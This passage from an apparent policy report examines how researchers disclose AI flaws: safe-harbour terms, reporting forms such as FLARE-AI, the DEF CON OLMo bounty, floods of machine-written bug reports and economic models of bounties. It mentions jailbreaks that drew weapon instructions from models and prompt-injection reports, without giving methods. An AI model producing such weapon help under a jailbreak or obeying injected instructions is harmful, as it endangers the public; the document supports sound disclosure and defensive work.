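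The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a travel site adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a tester may have permission from the travel site but not from the model's developer. The announcement also contains no explicit promise about account suspensions. An exemption from the terms of service might prevent some, but an automated filter could still suspend an account before anyone checked whether the exemption applied.

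The table compares what these policies cover.

| Policy | What it limits | Security vulnerabilities | Model-safety flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal computer-misuse charges | Yes | Uncertain |
| Copyright exemption for security research | Claims under section 1201 | Yes, with conditions | No separate exemption |
| OpenAI's safe harbour, as of March 2024 | Legal action by OpenAI | Yes | Academic research, with unclear limits |
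| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Legal action by Anthropic | Yes | Doubtful |
| IBM's safe harbour | Legal action by IBM | Yes | Outside its definition |
| HackerOne's older safe harbour | Legal action by the adopting company | Yes | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Legal action by the adopting company, and some of its terms of service | Those specific to AI | Yes |

### Permission to test and permission to publish

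A researcher who joins a private jailbreak programme gets clear permission to test but may lose the right to publish. Testing outside the programme leaves the researcher free to publish but may break the terms of service. Joining is the better choice for a professional bounty hunter, but an academic who needs a publication may prefer to take the legal risk or study something else.

Developers have good reasons to delay some publications. The 90 days in the 2024 proposal would usually give a developer time to act before attackers learned of the flaw. But Anthropic's secrecy rule for jailbreaks has no end date. A fixed end date, with an extension for findings that would still help someone build a weapon, would protect the public nearly as well as indefinite secrecy and let academics plan when to publish.

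Unclear rules can also discourage publication. The 2024 proposal reports that, in discussions among its authors and their colleagues, researchers were unsure whether to notify companies in advance, and whether to release their prompts or only describe the results. Some shared findings only with close contacts, which makes it harder for others to reproduce the work or learn from it.

### Do safe harbours bring in more researchers?

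Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 67 percent of those that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 percent of the others. The survey recorded what companies had written but not how many reports they received, so it can't show whether safe harbours help AI programmes attract researchers.

The gap may not reflect a special concern for AI testers. Policies that mention AI were also more likely to promise a response by a deadline (65 percent against 31) and to set out rules for testing (73 against 39). Companies with experienced security teams and good lawyers probably write longer policies, which include both AI terms and a safe harbour. If these companies also receive more reports, their size, pay or reputation could be the reason. Many of the safe-harbour clauses may protect only security research. Piao and colleagues recorded whether a policy had a safe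 harbour, and a policy can mention AI in one section while limiting its safe harbour to conventional vulnerabilities in another.

The evidence that legal risk deters people comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. Longpre et al. describe colleagues who waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work, or who chose harmless prompt attacks over more dangerous ones and text over images. Much of the research concentrated on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama 2, which people can download and test without risking the loss of an account. Llama 2 was also popular for other reasons, such as the deeper access that downloading gives. Legal risk may therefore change which models and flaws people study as well as how many people study them. That would still be a serious loss, because developers most need outside help with dangerous flaws and closed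 models.

These accounts came from people who had decided to do safety research. As the paper acknowledges, the accounts leave out anyone whom fear kept away, so they could understate the deterrent. But the 2024 proposal argued for a change that would benefit the work of the researchers who wrote it, and they had reason to emphasise the cases that supported it.

Fear of being sued has been enough to stop research elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because Elon Musk might sue them. The report doesn't show how common this reaction is, since the number who carried on is unknown. It also doesn't show whether a written promise not to sue would have changed anyone's mind.

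Besides lawsuits, some researchers fear losing the chance of a job at the company they test, according to a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. A safe harbour could do little about that, because a company doesn't have to explain why it hired someone else.

Neither the 2024 proposal nor the policy survey compares participation before and after a company adopted a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues leave the effect of policy design on reporting to future research. HackerOne suggests that researchers may favour programmes with its safe-harbour badge, but offers no figures and has an interest in customers adopting the terms. Even if it is right, those programmes might be attracting people who would otherwise have tested another company's products.

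HackerOne could test whether legal risk keeps researchers away by recording when each programme adopts the AI terms and comparing the number of people who send AI reports before and after. Programmes that have not yet adopted the terms would serve as a control. HackerOne would need to exclude companies that raised their rewards or added products at the same time, and to count people who had never reported an AI flaw anywhere on the platform. Randomly choosing which customers to invite first would make the comparison more reliable. A developer could test account protection in a similar way by offering registered research accounts to a random half of its applicants and counting how many in each half send a valid report.

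## Can researchers find out where to report?

While preparing their *FLARE-AI* paper, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or could not tell which one applied to the flaw they had found. These researchers were even less familiar with coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

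The finding comes from conversations, and the paper does not give a number for "many". The team also formally consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, including 14 academics and nine people who worked for AI developers. Awareness is probably even lower among the public, since people who deal with AI flaws professionally should know more about reporting than an amateur who finds one by accident.

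Developers add to the confusion by running several channels. Some have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and more than one of OpenAI's channels may cover the same flaw. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty programme.

The FLARE-AI website lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each one. A directory like this takes little effort to set up, but someone has to keep it current. The Anthropic form that the team examined in July 2025 appears to have belonged to the unpaid disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed to new reports.

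### Short forms and detailed ones

Once researchers find a form, they often can't tell whether they can stay anonymous, whether they may publish, or who else will see the report. Only three of the 12 systems in the study allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow publication, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One system, a framework from the intergovernmental OECD, has no public form, though some governments use it to share information internally.

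The forms also differ in how much work they require. The table shows seven of the existing systems and FLARE-AI, the reporting system the team built. The last column counts the kinds of information each form requests, such as the date, the effects of the flaw or the steps to reproduce it. CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
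|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic on HackerOne | Anthropic's | 5 | 9 to 20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23 to 29 | 13 |
| CISA | Any | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17 to 30 | 22 |

Security researchers said that too many required fields would discourage reports. The people who receive reports wanted more detail, and some developers asked for the reporter's country because their legal duties depend on it. Both concerns are reasonable. A reviewer who receives only "Claude gave a dangerous answer" has to write back for more information, and the researcher may have moved on by then.

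The number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's form has seven fields and covers 11 kinds of information, while the AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields and covers nine. A few broad text boxes can cover a lot, but the reviewer then has to find each fact in the researcher's prose. Longpre and colleagues don't measure how many people abandon a long form.

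### One jailbreak and four developers

The burden grows when a flaw affects several companies, such as when a researcher finds one technique that makes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) give practical help with a biological weapon.

OpenAI and Anthropic would each ask the researcher to apply to a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also accepts model-safety reports by email, without payment. Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe trying those tools. One, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", produced no acknowledgement. The other, a form for unlawful content, warned that Google might take no action. Neither let them explain how the jailbreak worked.

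SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The order in which the researcher contacts companies may also matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether the secrecy rules at OpenAI and Anthropic allow someone who has reported a jailbreak to either company to then tell another. A cautious researcher would therefore report to Google and SpaceXAI first, although they have the weakest channels, or ask for written permission to tell other companies before signing anything.

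A jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks would be easier to report, at least to Anthropic. Anyone can submit to its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report the same jailbreak to other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to political pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model. They may be right, but Anthropic also has a stronger case for secrecy about biological weapons.

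Both writers have a stake in the subject, since they are arguing for a new reporting body and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their claim that researchers outside the private programmes have nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak is a little too strong, because Anthropic has an email address for reports. But researchers who write to it may never hear back from a person, which makes it a poor place to send instructions for a weapon. Even Gleave, who has contacts at several developers, says companies dispute the severity of his organisation's findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

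### The same jailbreak through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one, which starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

For the biological jailbreak, the answers are no, yes and no. The first two answers determine which questions appear later, so this researcher would see questions about what access an attacker needs, but someone reporting biased output with no malicious use would not. Answering yes to the third question ends the report and shows guidance on which authorities to contact.

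The researcher then has to complete only six fields, which Longpre and colleagues list as an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. Contact details are optional. The researcher can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, the results of repeated tests, or a session number that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. The longer version also covers plans for publication, which help reviewers decide how urgent a report is. Of the 12 existing reporting systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's ask about publication plans.

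FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that links each piece of information to a shared definition. A developer's software can pick out the affected model and pass the report to the right team, and a database can convert the report's categories into its own. If the researcher has named all four companies' models, FLARE-AI preselects those companies along with suitable coordinators and databases. The researcher can change the selection or download the file and send it themselves. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

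Sending a biological jailbreak to a public database would be dangerous, so the design gives incident databases only the public information and gives developers the full technical details. A careful researcher would still check the list of recipients before submitting a report.

The routing depends on the researcher labelling the report accurately. The paper's sample report, for example, lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system but describes extracting weights from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It is also marked as having caused real-world harm, although it describes an experiment. OpenAI would still receive this report, but a program that read only the labels would record the wrong model and might treat an experimental result as an emergency.

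#### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote that it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They did not name these organizations. For other recipients, FLARE-AI produced a file and a list of places to send it.

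CERT/CC is the clearest example of a recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that users can send reports to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC. According to Longpre and colleagues, several of their collaborators have committed to connecting to the system. Those collaborators include MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Helping to design a form doesn't commit an organisation to reading the reports sent through it, so this shouldn't be taken as a list of recipients. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage.

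Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates and review times to future work. During development, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option on some questions. The participants had already agreed to write a report, so these sessions could not show whether the form leads more people to report.

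FLARE-AI would probably help most with flaws that affect many companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Saving that time might persuade a researcher to tell all 12 instead of one. A researcher who wants to report a ChatGPT bug for a bounty would gain much less, since OpenAI's form has only four required fields and FLARE-AI pays nothing.

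### What reviewers learned at DEF CON

Even with a better form, it can be unclear what counts as a good report. In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas explored this question with a bounty on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), companies had no standard way to accept findings about AI flaws at the time, and many of the reports they received concerned tricks that few other users would discover.

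*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the event's organisers published a model card, which sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately filled it with claims that OLMo could not meet. Participants had to show that the model failed to meet one of these claims. A panel from the institute and its safety partner judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence, and in contradiction with the documentation. Over two days, the panel reviewed 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

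The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The usual reason was that the participant had shown one harmful answer to one prompt, where the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. Security specialists are used to proving a bug with a single demonstration, because software that leaks a password once is broken. A language model's answers vary, and its filters are never perfect. If a filter is known to miss 1 percent of harmful requests, someone who tries 300 of them should expect about three to get through. A report of those three answers would add nothing to what the developer already knew. A report that the filter misses 40 percent of requests written as poems would reveal a pattern that the developer could fix. (The numbers are invented.)

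At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Most developers could also see failed attempts in their own logs if the report identifies the session. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

#### Small rewards and their side effects

To keep people engaged, the panel changed the rules on the first day and began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then produced single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

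One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts, encouraged by the $50 rewards, and frustrated again when they ended. After several conversations with the panel, he produced two systematic demonstrations that earned $500 each, and he won a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 altogether, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small rewards. They recommend that developers recognise single examples but limit how many they pay for.

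One person's story is weak evidence about incentives, but it is consistent with the rest of the event. Participants learned what a good report looked like mainly by talking to reviewers, and volunteers were there to help. Most of those who succeeded used a simple web interface instead of the more powerful programming tools. Someone who reports from home can't talk to reviewers or get help from volunteers, and may take a standard rejection as final. Published examples of accepted reports would partly replace that help, and McGregor and colleagues suggest a public list of them.

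#### Judging what a model should do

A second participant, with a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which could include legal advice. The panel accepted his report and changed the model card to rule out legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues say that this makes harm by responsible users much less likely. That seems optimistic, because the model still gives the advice and few people read a model card before asking a question. But the case does show why documentation matters to researchers, since nobody can demonstrate that a model has failed if its developer never stated what it should and shouldn't do.

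Reviewers also need to know what they are testing. During the event, the panel discovered that it had connected OLMo to its safety filter, WildGuard, more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, so some requests got through. Participants couldn't see this, and many of their reports were therefore partly about the connection between the two systems. A developer that looked only at the model would have searched for the fault in the wrong place.

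Judging some reports required specialist knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance or how a court would treat a claim. The panel had suitable experts, and the range of questions was limited because most participants came from similar backgrounds. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would need a much broader set of reviewers. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

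### A shared coordination centre

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors, some of whom had taken part in the DEF CON exercise, published a proposal called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, it recommended a standard template for flaw reports and good-faith rules for the people who write them. The proposal also called on developers to open broad disclosure programmes with legal protection and to support a shared Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd, whose founder was a co-author, says the centre would route reports to the affected companies and manage the timing of publication.

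The proposal responds to many jailbreakers' habit of posting their methods on social media. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. FLARE-AI supplies the template and some of the routing, but no reviewers.

Routing reports without screening them multiplies the work of review. If 100 people each send a report to ten developers, the developers have 1,000 reports to read. If a centre reads the 100 reports first and finds that 70 are invalid, it sends the other 30 to each developer, and the total falls to 400, made up of 100 read by the centre and 300 by the developers. Each developer would still need to test the valid reports on its own models, and the centre would need each developer's documentation to judge what counts as a failure.

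Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a central body more power. It would check researchers' identities, grade every jailbreak on a common scale, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and pay bounties from a fund the developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each company took to fix them, which would put pressure on slow companies in a way a router can't. The main drawback is that the body would hold working methods for misusing the most capable models, so a single leak could affect every developer.

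CERT/CC already does much of this for software and has coordinated reports since 1988, so extending its work to AI is probably easier than starting from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also arranged an agreement among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks, but outside researchers can't tell how much they share.

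Coordination will stay difficult while organisations disagree about basic terms. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, now files every new submission as a "report" rather than a vulnerability, because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. That is sensible for a database, but a company that pays by severity has to decide what counts as a vulnerability before the field has agreed on a definition.

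### Silence and disputes

Finding the right channel does little good if nobody answers. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, bounty hunters rated poor responsiveness as the greatest challenge of their work, with a score of 0.130, followed by dissatisfaction with the response at 0.120. Unclear scope scored 0.082 and legal threats 0.028. A respondent would rate poor responsiveness a bigger challenge than legal threats about 82 percent of the time, by the formula used earlier for the benefits of bounty work. The respondents tested ordinary software, often under programmes with a safe harbour, so legal threats might rank higher among people who test AI models.

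Hunters also meant different things by a slow response. Of the 17 interviewees who discussed it, five cared about the time to payment, while others mentioned the first reply, the decision on severity or the fix. A programme that acknowledges every report within an hour could still seem unresponsive. Four interviewees wanted regular updates when a payment was late, and one said delays were acceptable as long as the updates came. Updates take much less work than faster fixes, so they are an obvious first step for an AI developer that needs months to retrain a model.

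Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment, usually about whether the bug was valid, how severe it was or whether someone else had reported it first. Eight thought that managers had misunderstood the report. Five suspected companies of tricking researchers to avoid paying, for example by asking for more information, quietly fixing the bug and then lowering its severity. An outsider can rarely prove this, since only the company can see when it learned of the bug. Six interviewees admitted that researchers' reports were sometimes unclear.

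Two of the 24 participants said they might not report a possible bug at all, to avoid an argument over scope. This doesn't show how common the problem is, but withheld reports never appear in a programme's statistics, so a developer could lose them without noticing. Another participant said exploiting a bug became more tempting after a frustrating experience with a programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also leave jailbreak reports unanswered because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports. A law requiring companies to acknowledge reports would at least remove the advantage of pretending not to have seen them.

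Researchers can ask a bounty platform to mediate a dispute with a company. Eight interviewees described mediation negatively and five positively. The supporters said that mediators helped managers understand technical points. Four of the critics thought that platforms favoured the companies that paid them. Platforms also generally can't overrule a company's decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals about jailbreaks, and a company would need its senior leaders' approval to override the expert. That would protect researchers more than mediation does. But if developers funded the body that chose the expert, researchers would have the same reason to doubt its independence as they have to doubt the platforms'.

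## What has the flood of machine-written reports changed?

A language model can write a convincing bug report in seconds, but a reviewer may still need hours to check whether it is true. Programmes used to worry mainly that too few people would send reports, but some now receive more than they can read.

A backlog of reports can grow quickly. For example, a hypothetical team that can review 20 reports a day easily keeps up with 18. If submissions double to 36, the backlog grows by 16 a day and reaches 480 after 30 days. A new report then waits 24 days for its first reading, whether it describes a serious leak or no real flaw. Bounty hunters complain most about slow replies, so the delays caused by bad reports can drive away people who send good ones.

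Even when programmes received fewer reports, most earned nothing. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, says the company has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions (19 percent) received since its public programme opened in December 2017. Programmes could manage that ratio when bad reports took some effort to write.

### What programmes did in 2026

The curl project, which a small team maintains, had paid rewards for reported vulnerabilities since April 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), considered removing the rewards because of "slop", or careless AI-generated text. He accepted that this would also put off some highly skilled researchers. He doubted that it would stop the flood of reports entirely, since many senders seemed to believe they were helping.

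In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of the bounty, which closed on 1 February. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his explanation that worthless reports took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes required a long time to disprove. He had also come to suspect many reporters of bad faith, because they exaggerated whatever they found and rarely helped to improve the software. In February, the Node.js project went further in one respect by stopping researchers with no track record on HackerOne from submitting anything.

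#### Bugcrowd

In March, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334 percent in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports that people had produced in the traditional way. Most of the new reports were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

Some reports came from inexperienced researchers who had not checked their AI agents' output, and others came from automated pipelines that sent almost identical reports in bulk. Bugcrowd also linked some accounts to security companies that seemed to be training AI systems on its triage decisions. These companies used several accounts to send thin reports and learn which ones reviewers would accept. Lower rewards would do little to deter them, since they want the reviewer's verdict more than the money.

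Bugcrowd said it would permanently ban accounts that submitted reports in bulk, subject to appeal. Ten invalid reports in a row would lead to a review and possibly a 30-day suspension. In May it began requiring proof of identity for all submissions to its managed bounty programmes, but left unpaid disclosure programmes open to unverified accounts. It also limited how many reports a researcher with a poor record could have open at once, and added a CAPTCHA to every submission.

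#### GitHub

GitHub tightened its standards in May, as it explains in *Raising the bar*. Researchers must now demonstrate a working attack rather than only describe what might happen. If a report reveals no significant risk but leads GitHub to improve its code or documentation, the researcher gets merchandise instead of money.

In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public programme and a permanent invitation-only one. The new terms apply to reports submitted on or after 27 July.

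| Severity | Public reward | Invited reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's public rewards are now at most half of what they were, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A newcomer who qualifies for the VIP tier with two high-severity findings earns $10,000 for them, $30,000 less than an invited researcher would. A newcomer who qualifies with seven minor findings earns only $5,250 less than an invited researcher would, which is odd for a scheme that is supposed to favour quality over quantity.

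The split rewards proven researchers and gives newcomers a clear route to better pay. But GitHub has cut newcomers' first rewards, so some of the most capable may prefer to start elsewhere.

Apple put a cap on open reports in August, and Google paused reports about its open-source products in October.

### When the reports are good

The curl project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, found GitHub unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. From then on, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "the slop situation is not a problem anymore". The project was receiving more reports than ever, almost all showed signs of AI assistance, and the share it confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16 percent.

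The number of real findings rose over the year. By early April, curl was receiving reports at just over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* reports that curl was getting more than one a day and had 13 vulnerabilities waiting for publication with the next release, already a record. The October release fixed 22, and Stenberg (2026) rated one of them high-severity, only the third since 2021. An Anthropic employee had found it with the company's new scanner for open-source code.

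AI tools still tend to describe ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) assessed one batch of 45 AI findings and confirmed 11 percent as vulnerabilities, while 80 percent were just bugs. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one, which was of low severity. These tools found real bugs worth fixing, but their labels would have been a poor basis for deciding rewards.

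Removing the bounty may well have helped end curl's flood of bad reports, because Bugcrowd's queues, which included paid programmes, were filling with them in the same month that curl's reports improved. But curl had also changed platforms twice and AI tools were getting better, and one project's experience can't separate these causes.

Curl's experience does not show that rewards are unnecessary. Curl runs on billions of devices, and companies that sell or develop AI tools have their own reasons for showing they can find flaws in it. A little-known AI product without a bounty would probably get much less attention.

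#### Pausing, then sharing the work

Good reports overloaded curl's maintainers in a different way because the maintainers couldn't dismiss them. They refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Stenberg promised to keep serving customers with paid support contracts, but no new customers signed up. He judged the pause a success for the maintainers, though he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

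Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws on a public page, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Reports of more serious flaws remain private. The change affects most submissions, because more than 90 percent in recent years have been below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less time, but he hopes that more people will share the work. He can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because researchers can appeal to have them added to the public CVE list.

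The drawback is that attackers see a flaw before curl releases the fix. Public review would also help less with a hosted chatbot, since outsiders can't inspect its code or change its safeguards.

### Is the same happening to AI programmes?

There is little direct evidence. GitHub regularly receives reports of prompt injection in material that a user chose to give an AI tool, and of language models producing unexpected output from untrusted text. GitHub doesn't say how many it receives, but they are common enough that it lists them among its examples of reports it won't normally reward.

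GitHub's reason is that users are responsible for choosing what to trust. This makes sense when someone downloads and runs a stranger's program, but it is less convincing when someone asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's message, because that user agreed to let the assistant read the message, not follow its instructions. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring the victim to trust malicious content, but its rule excludes many attacks that OpenAI's safety programme would consider.

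People who report flaws to OpenAI through Bugcrowd face at least some of the platform's new controls. Bugcrowd didn't say how much of the March flood reached OpenAI, or how much of it concerned AI flaws. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it rewards but not the number it receives.

Model-safety programmes would probably be vulnerable to a similar flood if they were open to everyone and paid for small findings. At DEF CON in 2024, a $50 reward led participants to produce single-prompt jailbreaks in bulk. Private programmes for biological jailbreaks avoid most of this problem by admitting only selected people.

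### A race between researchers and attackers

To judge the new rules, a developer needs to weigh the time the rules save reviewers against the flaws that researchers no longer report. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) provides a starting point, a model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same flaws.

The developer moves first, by choosing when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Three groups then decide how hard to search:

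- expert researchers, who can find severe flaws
- less skilled researchers, who look only for minor ones
- attackers, who look only for severe flaws because minor ones are worth little to them

Only the first person to find a flaw gains from it. If a researcher is first, the developer pays a bounty. If an attacker is first, the developer suffers a breach. In the main version of the model, where experts concentrate on severe flaws, each side's effort is

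expert's effort = chance that a severe flaw remains × (bounty + value of reputation) ÷ (number searching × expert's cost factor)

attacker's effort = chance that a severe flaw remains × illicit gain ÷ (number searching × attacker's cost factor)

"Number searching" counts both experts and attackers. If the two cost factors are equal and a flaw is worth 30 to an expert and 90 to an attacker, attackers search three times as hard as experts. Raising the bounty makes experts search harder, which makes them more likely to find the flaw before attackers do.

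A developer should limit its bounties, because it also pays for severe flaws that researchers would have found anyway. In the model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises by 50 cents for each additional dollar a breach would cost. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar's worth of reputation a researcher gains, so public credit can replace part of the payment. If AI tools reduce attackers' costs more than researchers' costs, the developer has to pay more.

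Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a bounty programme always increases the developer's expected profit when conditions allow it to work. But their profit calculation leaves out the cost of reading reports. They acknowledge that more reports can create a backlog while doing little to prevent attacks. The main version of their model also fixes the number of researchers in advance, so it can't show how many researchers a new rule would drive away.

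### What happens when the rules get stricter

Oyama and colleagues add both missing parts. In their version, experts join only if their expected gain covers the participation cost, which might be the time needed to prepare a demonstration or the risk of losing a deposit. The developer also pays to process reports, and the number of reports rises in proportion to the experts' total search effort:

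developer's cost = expected breach damage + expected bounties + triage burden × total search effort

Stricter rules raise the participation cost for researchers. They leave attackers unaffected, because nobody has to register on Bugcrowd to exploit a flaw. (An attacker who also has a researcher's account might be caught by an identity check, but that is a minor exception.)

In the paper's worked example, ten attackers are searching, a breach costs 30 and the bounty is 20.46, all in arbitrary units. The platform then raises the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.175. The table shows the results, some of them calculated from the paper's figures.

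| | Before the stricter rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Search effort per expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that a given expert finds a remaining flaw first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chance that any expert finds it first | 44% | 20% |
| Chance that any attacker finds it first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected breach damage | 8.64 | 12.21 |
| Expected bounties | 4.46 | 2.07 |
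| Total cost if triage is free | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Cost of triage at a burden of 0.4 | 3.70 | 1.47 |
| Total cost at a burden of 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

(The chances for experts and attackers add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of a simplification in the formula.)

About two-thirds of the experts leave. Those who stay search harder because they have fewer rivals, but not nearly enough to make up for those who left, so attackers find more flaws first. When triage is free, the developer saves 2.39 on bounties but loses 3.57 to extra breaches, which raises its total cost by 1.18.

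At a triage burden of 0.4, the smaller pool also saves 2.23 in review, and the developer's total cost falls by 1.05. The break-even point is the added cost divided by the fall in search effort:

1.18 ÷ (9.25 − 3.68) ≈ 0.21

A developer with a lower triage burden than this loses from the stricter rules, and one with a higher burden gains.

#### Why the platform may not notice

Each remaining expert's chance of being first and the average expert's expected income from bounties both rise by about a third. A platform that tracks earnings or success rates per researcher would see both improve, even though the chance that any researcher finds a given flaw before an attacker does falls by more than half.

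Something similar could happen at GitHub if its best researchers earn more in the invited programme while fewer newcomers look for flaws. GitHub could check for this by counting the severe flaws reported through both programmes, along with those it learns about from attacks or its own staff.

#### What the developer can do about it

A developer could respond to stricter rules by changing its bounty. Oyama and colleagues calculate that, at a triage burden of 0.2, a developer that always sets the best bounty would raise it from 17.34 to 19.67. It would keep only 42 percent of its experts, and its cost would still rise from 14.56 to 14.99.

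In the worked example, such a developer never gains from stricter platform rules. If it wants fewer researchers, it can lower its own bounty, which also saves money. GitHub did something similar when it cut its public rewards. But this reasoning depends on lower rewards reducing the number of reports, and the 2026 surge followed better AI tools, not higher rewards.

The stricter rules raise the developer's cost most where a breach would be most expensive. When triage is free, they add 0.51 to that cost if a breach costs 10, but 11.01 if it costs 100. In the second case, the bounty is too low to keep any experts once the rules apply.

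A developer can check whether a rule has helped by comparing its savings with the most that the rule could have cost. If every severe flaw that researchers stopped reporting went to an attacker instead, the rule would still be worthwhile when

savings on triage and bounties > cost of a breach × fall in valid severe reports

For example, suppose a rule saves $200,000 but the developer receives three fewer severe reports. If a breach costs $50,000, the added damage is at most $150,000, so the rule has helped. If a breach costs $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might find all three flaws or none. Waiting for breaches to settle the question would take too long. In the worked case, a developer could detect the fall in reports from about 13 reports but would need at least 112 breaches to detect the added damage.

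#### How far to trust the numbers

The model's biggest omission is spam. It includes only reports from experts who are genuinely searching for vulnerabilities, while the rules are meant to stop people who aren't, so it leaves out the main benefit of a successful rule. It also assumes that every report takes equally long to process, although a reviewer can reject obvious nonsense much faster than they can assess a real finding.

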